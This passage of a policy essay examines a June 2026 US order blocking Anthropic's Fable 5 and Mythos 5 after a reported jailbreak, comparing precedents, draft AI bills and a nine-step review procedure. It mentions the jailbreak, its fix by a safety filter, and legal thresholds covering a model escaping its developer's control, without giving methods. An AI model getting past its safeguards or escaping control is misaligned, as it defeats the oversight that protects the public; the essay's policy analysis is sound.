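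*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* suggests a compromise that bases scrutiny on how an open model compares with the best closed ones. Developers whose open models surpass the best closed models would face the most demanding tests, an outside audit, and continuous monitoring after release. This would leave most open models alone while still covering the first one to move ahead of the closed models.

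Because the baseline changes, each restriction should have an end date and lapse automatically unless the government tests again and gives new reasons. A company also needs a way to appeal to someone who did not make the decision and can see the secret evidence. The appeal has to be fast, since a ruling after three months would have been useless against an order that lasted 18 days.

### Evidence that the public can't see

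Governments often reply that they can't explain a restriction without helping the enemy. American officials said much the same about encryption in the 1990s, when export law treated strong encryption software as a weapon. Congress asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to examine the policy. The council's 16-member committee included a former deputy director of the National Security Agency and Martin Hellman, one of the inventors of modern public-key encryption. Thirteen members obtained security clearances and received secret briefings.

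*Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) concluded that people could debate cryptography policy reasonably without classified information. The secret details mattered for operations and particular cases but were not essential to the general arguments on either side. The report recommended gradually loosening export controls on cryptography, not abolishing them, and the government lifted most of them in 2000.

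This is a strong precedent for publishing the August framework, which isn't classified, and the level of risk at which a model becomes too dangerous. It is a weaker precedent for publishing the evidence against Fable 5, because the committee accepted that secrets can matter in a particular case. The study also took far longer than any review of a new model could.

The dispute over bird flu research in 2011 and 2012 is closer to a decision about one model. Two research groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had altered H5N1 flu viruses so that they spread through the air between ferrets. The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to read the papers before publication. In December 2011 the board recommended publishing the general findings without the details that would let somebody repeat the experiments.

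The plan was to give the full details to scientists who needed them, much like trusted access to an AI model, but officials could not find a practical way. In March 2012 the panel reviewed revised papers and heard new evidence, including a secret briefing. It now voted for full publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and 12 to six for Fouchier's. The revised papers made clearer that Fouchier's virus had not killed the ferrets that caught it through the air. Panel members also thought the findings could help countries watch for dangerous mutations in wild viruses.

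The panel had named the harm, published its reasons and the result of its vote, and changed its mind within about three months. That is much more than the public got in June 2026, even though the subject was a possible pandemic. But the process was flawed. One of the six dissenters, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, complained that the organisers of the March meeting had picked speakers who favoured publication. The Dutch government also made Fouchier apply for an export licence before he could send his revised paper to the journal *Science*, so the two countries used different procedures for the same research.

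A similar panel for AI could include cleared experts from outside the government and from companies other than the one under review. It could keep a jailbreak secret and still publish the harm, the baseline, the vote and the date of the next review. Keeping the prompts secret is reasonable, but publishing how many other models can do the same thing would give an attacker almost no help.

### Proposals for a law

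Anthropic's draft bill would give a judge the final decision on blocking a model. The Commerce Department would have to ask a judge in Washington to block it, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

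Independent evaluators would register with the department and periodically examine companies and their models. If they found an imminent risk of this kind, they would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. The companies could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Even so, an evaluator who wants to be hired again would have a reason to be lenient.

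The bill drew angry criticism from people who want stricter regulation. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) calls Anthropic's bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan. He thinks Anthropic's bill would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now, and that the company's business interests had won. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic said it would revise the draft after the criticism.

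Neely (2026), in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, gives Anthropic some credit because a court-enforceable test is far more useful than voluntary principles, but warns that regulated companies tend to "set the bar where the proposer can clear it". He expects the definitions and the burden of proof to matter more than the headline numbers.

The $1 billion threshold, for example, sets the size of the harm but is of little use without an agreed probability. In the invented example above, the model raises the chance of a $10 billion attack by 0.4 percentage points, to 1.4%. One judge could call that a risk of more than $1 billion, because the attack would do $10 billion in damage. Another could say that an attack with a 1.4% chance isn't imminent.

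Hashim is probably right that the bill would make models harder to stop, but that difficulty would also have protected Anthropic from an order like Lutnick's, because Commerce would have had to show a judge more than verbal evidence of a jailbreak. A law can reduce this conflict by letting officials act alone for a few days, then requiring a judge's approval.

In November Amodei published a broader plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposed laws based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of the whole field. The speed limit might be a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. The government could also block risky training.

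*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) is a proposal based on how the United States already handles nuclear materials, pathogens and weapons. Within six months, federal agencies and national laboratories would publish a scale of AI hazards covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Each level would require particular safeguards. As they do at big banks and nuclear plants, federal examiners would work inside the leading companies, with full access to models and facilities. Military and intelligence AI would also need independent testing, and contractors who knowingly hid serious risks could face penalties.

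Both plans put outsiders inside the companies before release, when they can still change something. The main difference is who the outsiders work for. Amodei's model is Anthropic's existing arrangement with independent groups that the company chose to let in, such as METR. The framework's examiners would work for the government. This would keep companies from choosing their own examiners, but federal employees answer to an administration that may be feuding with the company they examine. The framework is meant to limit that danger by keeping examiners out of business decisions and content moderation. It would be safer to have both kinds of evaluator test a model separately and publish where they disagree.

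The framework does better on equal treatment because it would apply the same public scale to every company. Amodei pays more attention to the dangers models pose before release, since his speed limit would apply to a company's internal work. The framework also omits several steps. Its hazard levels don't depend on a baseline, so a model could need the strictest safeguards even if anyone could download five equally dangerous ones. It also has no method for weighing the costs of a restriction, no procedure for disagreements between an examiner and a company, and no appeal.

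Neither plan is close to becoming law. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's ideas were poorly received outside Anthropic. Senators had been working on their own draft since at least September. It would give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. In a letter to Senate leaders that month, published by ARI (2026), the signing groups opposed trading strong state laws for weaker federal ones. They also asked for mandatory independent audits and for standards set by the government instead of the companies. The hazard scale would meet the request for government standards, but a bill written by Anthropic would not.

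### The order of 12 June, step by step

The table applies the procedure to Lutnick's order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. "Unknown" means that officials may have taken the step in private but the public cannot check.

| Step | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| State the harm and who would cause it | Failed | The letter named no attacker and no attack |
| Fix the baseline | Unknown | Officials published no comparison with other models |
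| Measure uplift with safeguards on and off | Unknown | Government testers examined the safeguards, but their results are secret |
| Estimate the marginal risk | Unknown | No estimate is public |
| Count the costs | Failed | The order locked out defenders and some of the engineers needed for the repair |
| Compare narrower measures | Failed | It covered Mythos 5 as well, though the jailbreak concerned only Fable 5 |
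| Disclose interests | Failed | The public learned of Amazon's role from the press, and other companies that called officials remain unnamed |
| Apply one threshold | Unknown | The government has published no threshold |
| Set an end date and allow an appeal | Failed | The order applied "until further notice" and didn't say what Anthropic had to fix |

The order fails five of the nine steps and clearly meets none. Some of these judgments are debatable. Sacks said that officials first asked Anthropic to fix the jailbreak. If so, they did try something narrower, at least for Fable 5. The eventual fix was "a single safety filter", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*. Officials could have demanded that filter on the first day and given Anthropic a deadline.

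The evidence on equal treatment is mixed. On 12 June officials may have known of no other model on general sale at Mythos's level, and they soon limited GPT-5.6 too, though by request rather than by order. Lutnick later said his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. He didn't say what standard the model had met, so the next developer can't tell what it would need to do to get the same approval.

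The government's best defence is that it thought it was dealing with an emergency. Nobody can run a trial with human testers in a day, and officials who wait for a perfect estimate may act too late. But three of the failed steps would have taken an afternoon at most. Lutnick could have named the harm in a sentence, limited the order to Fable 5 and set it to expire after 14 days unless renewed. If the details were too sensitive to publish, he could have given them to Anthropic confidentially in writing.

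None of this shows that Fable 5 was safe, because the four unknown steps include all the ones that measure the danger. The government could supply much of the missing information without describing the jailbreak. CAISI could publish how often the old and new safeguards failed in its tests, what the testers obtained when the safeguards failed, and which other models could already provide it.
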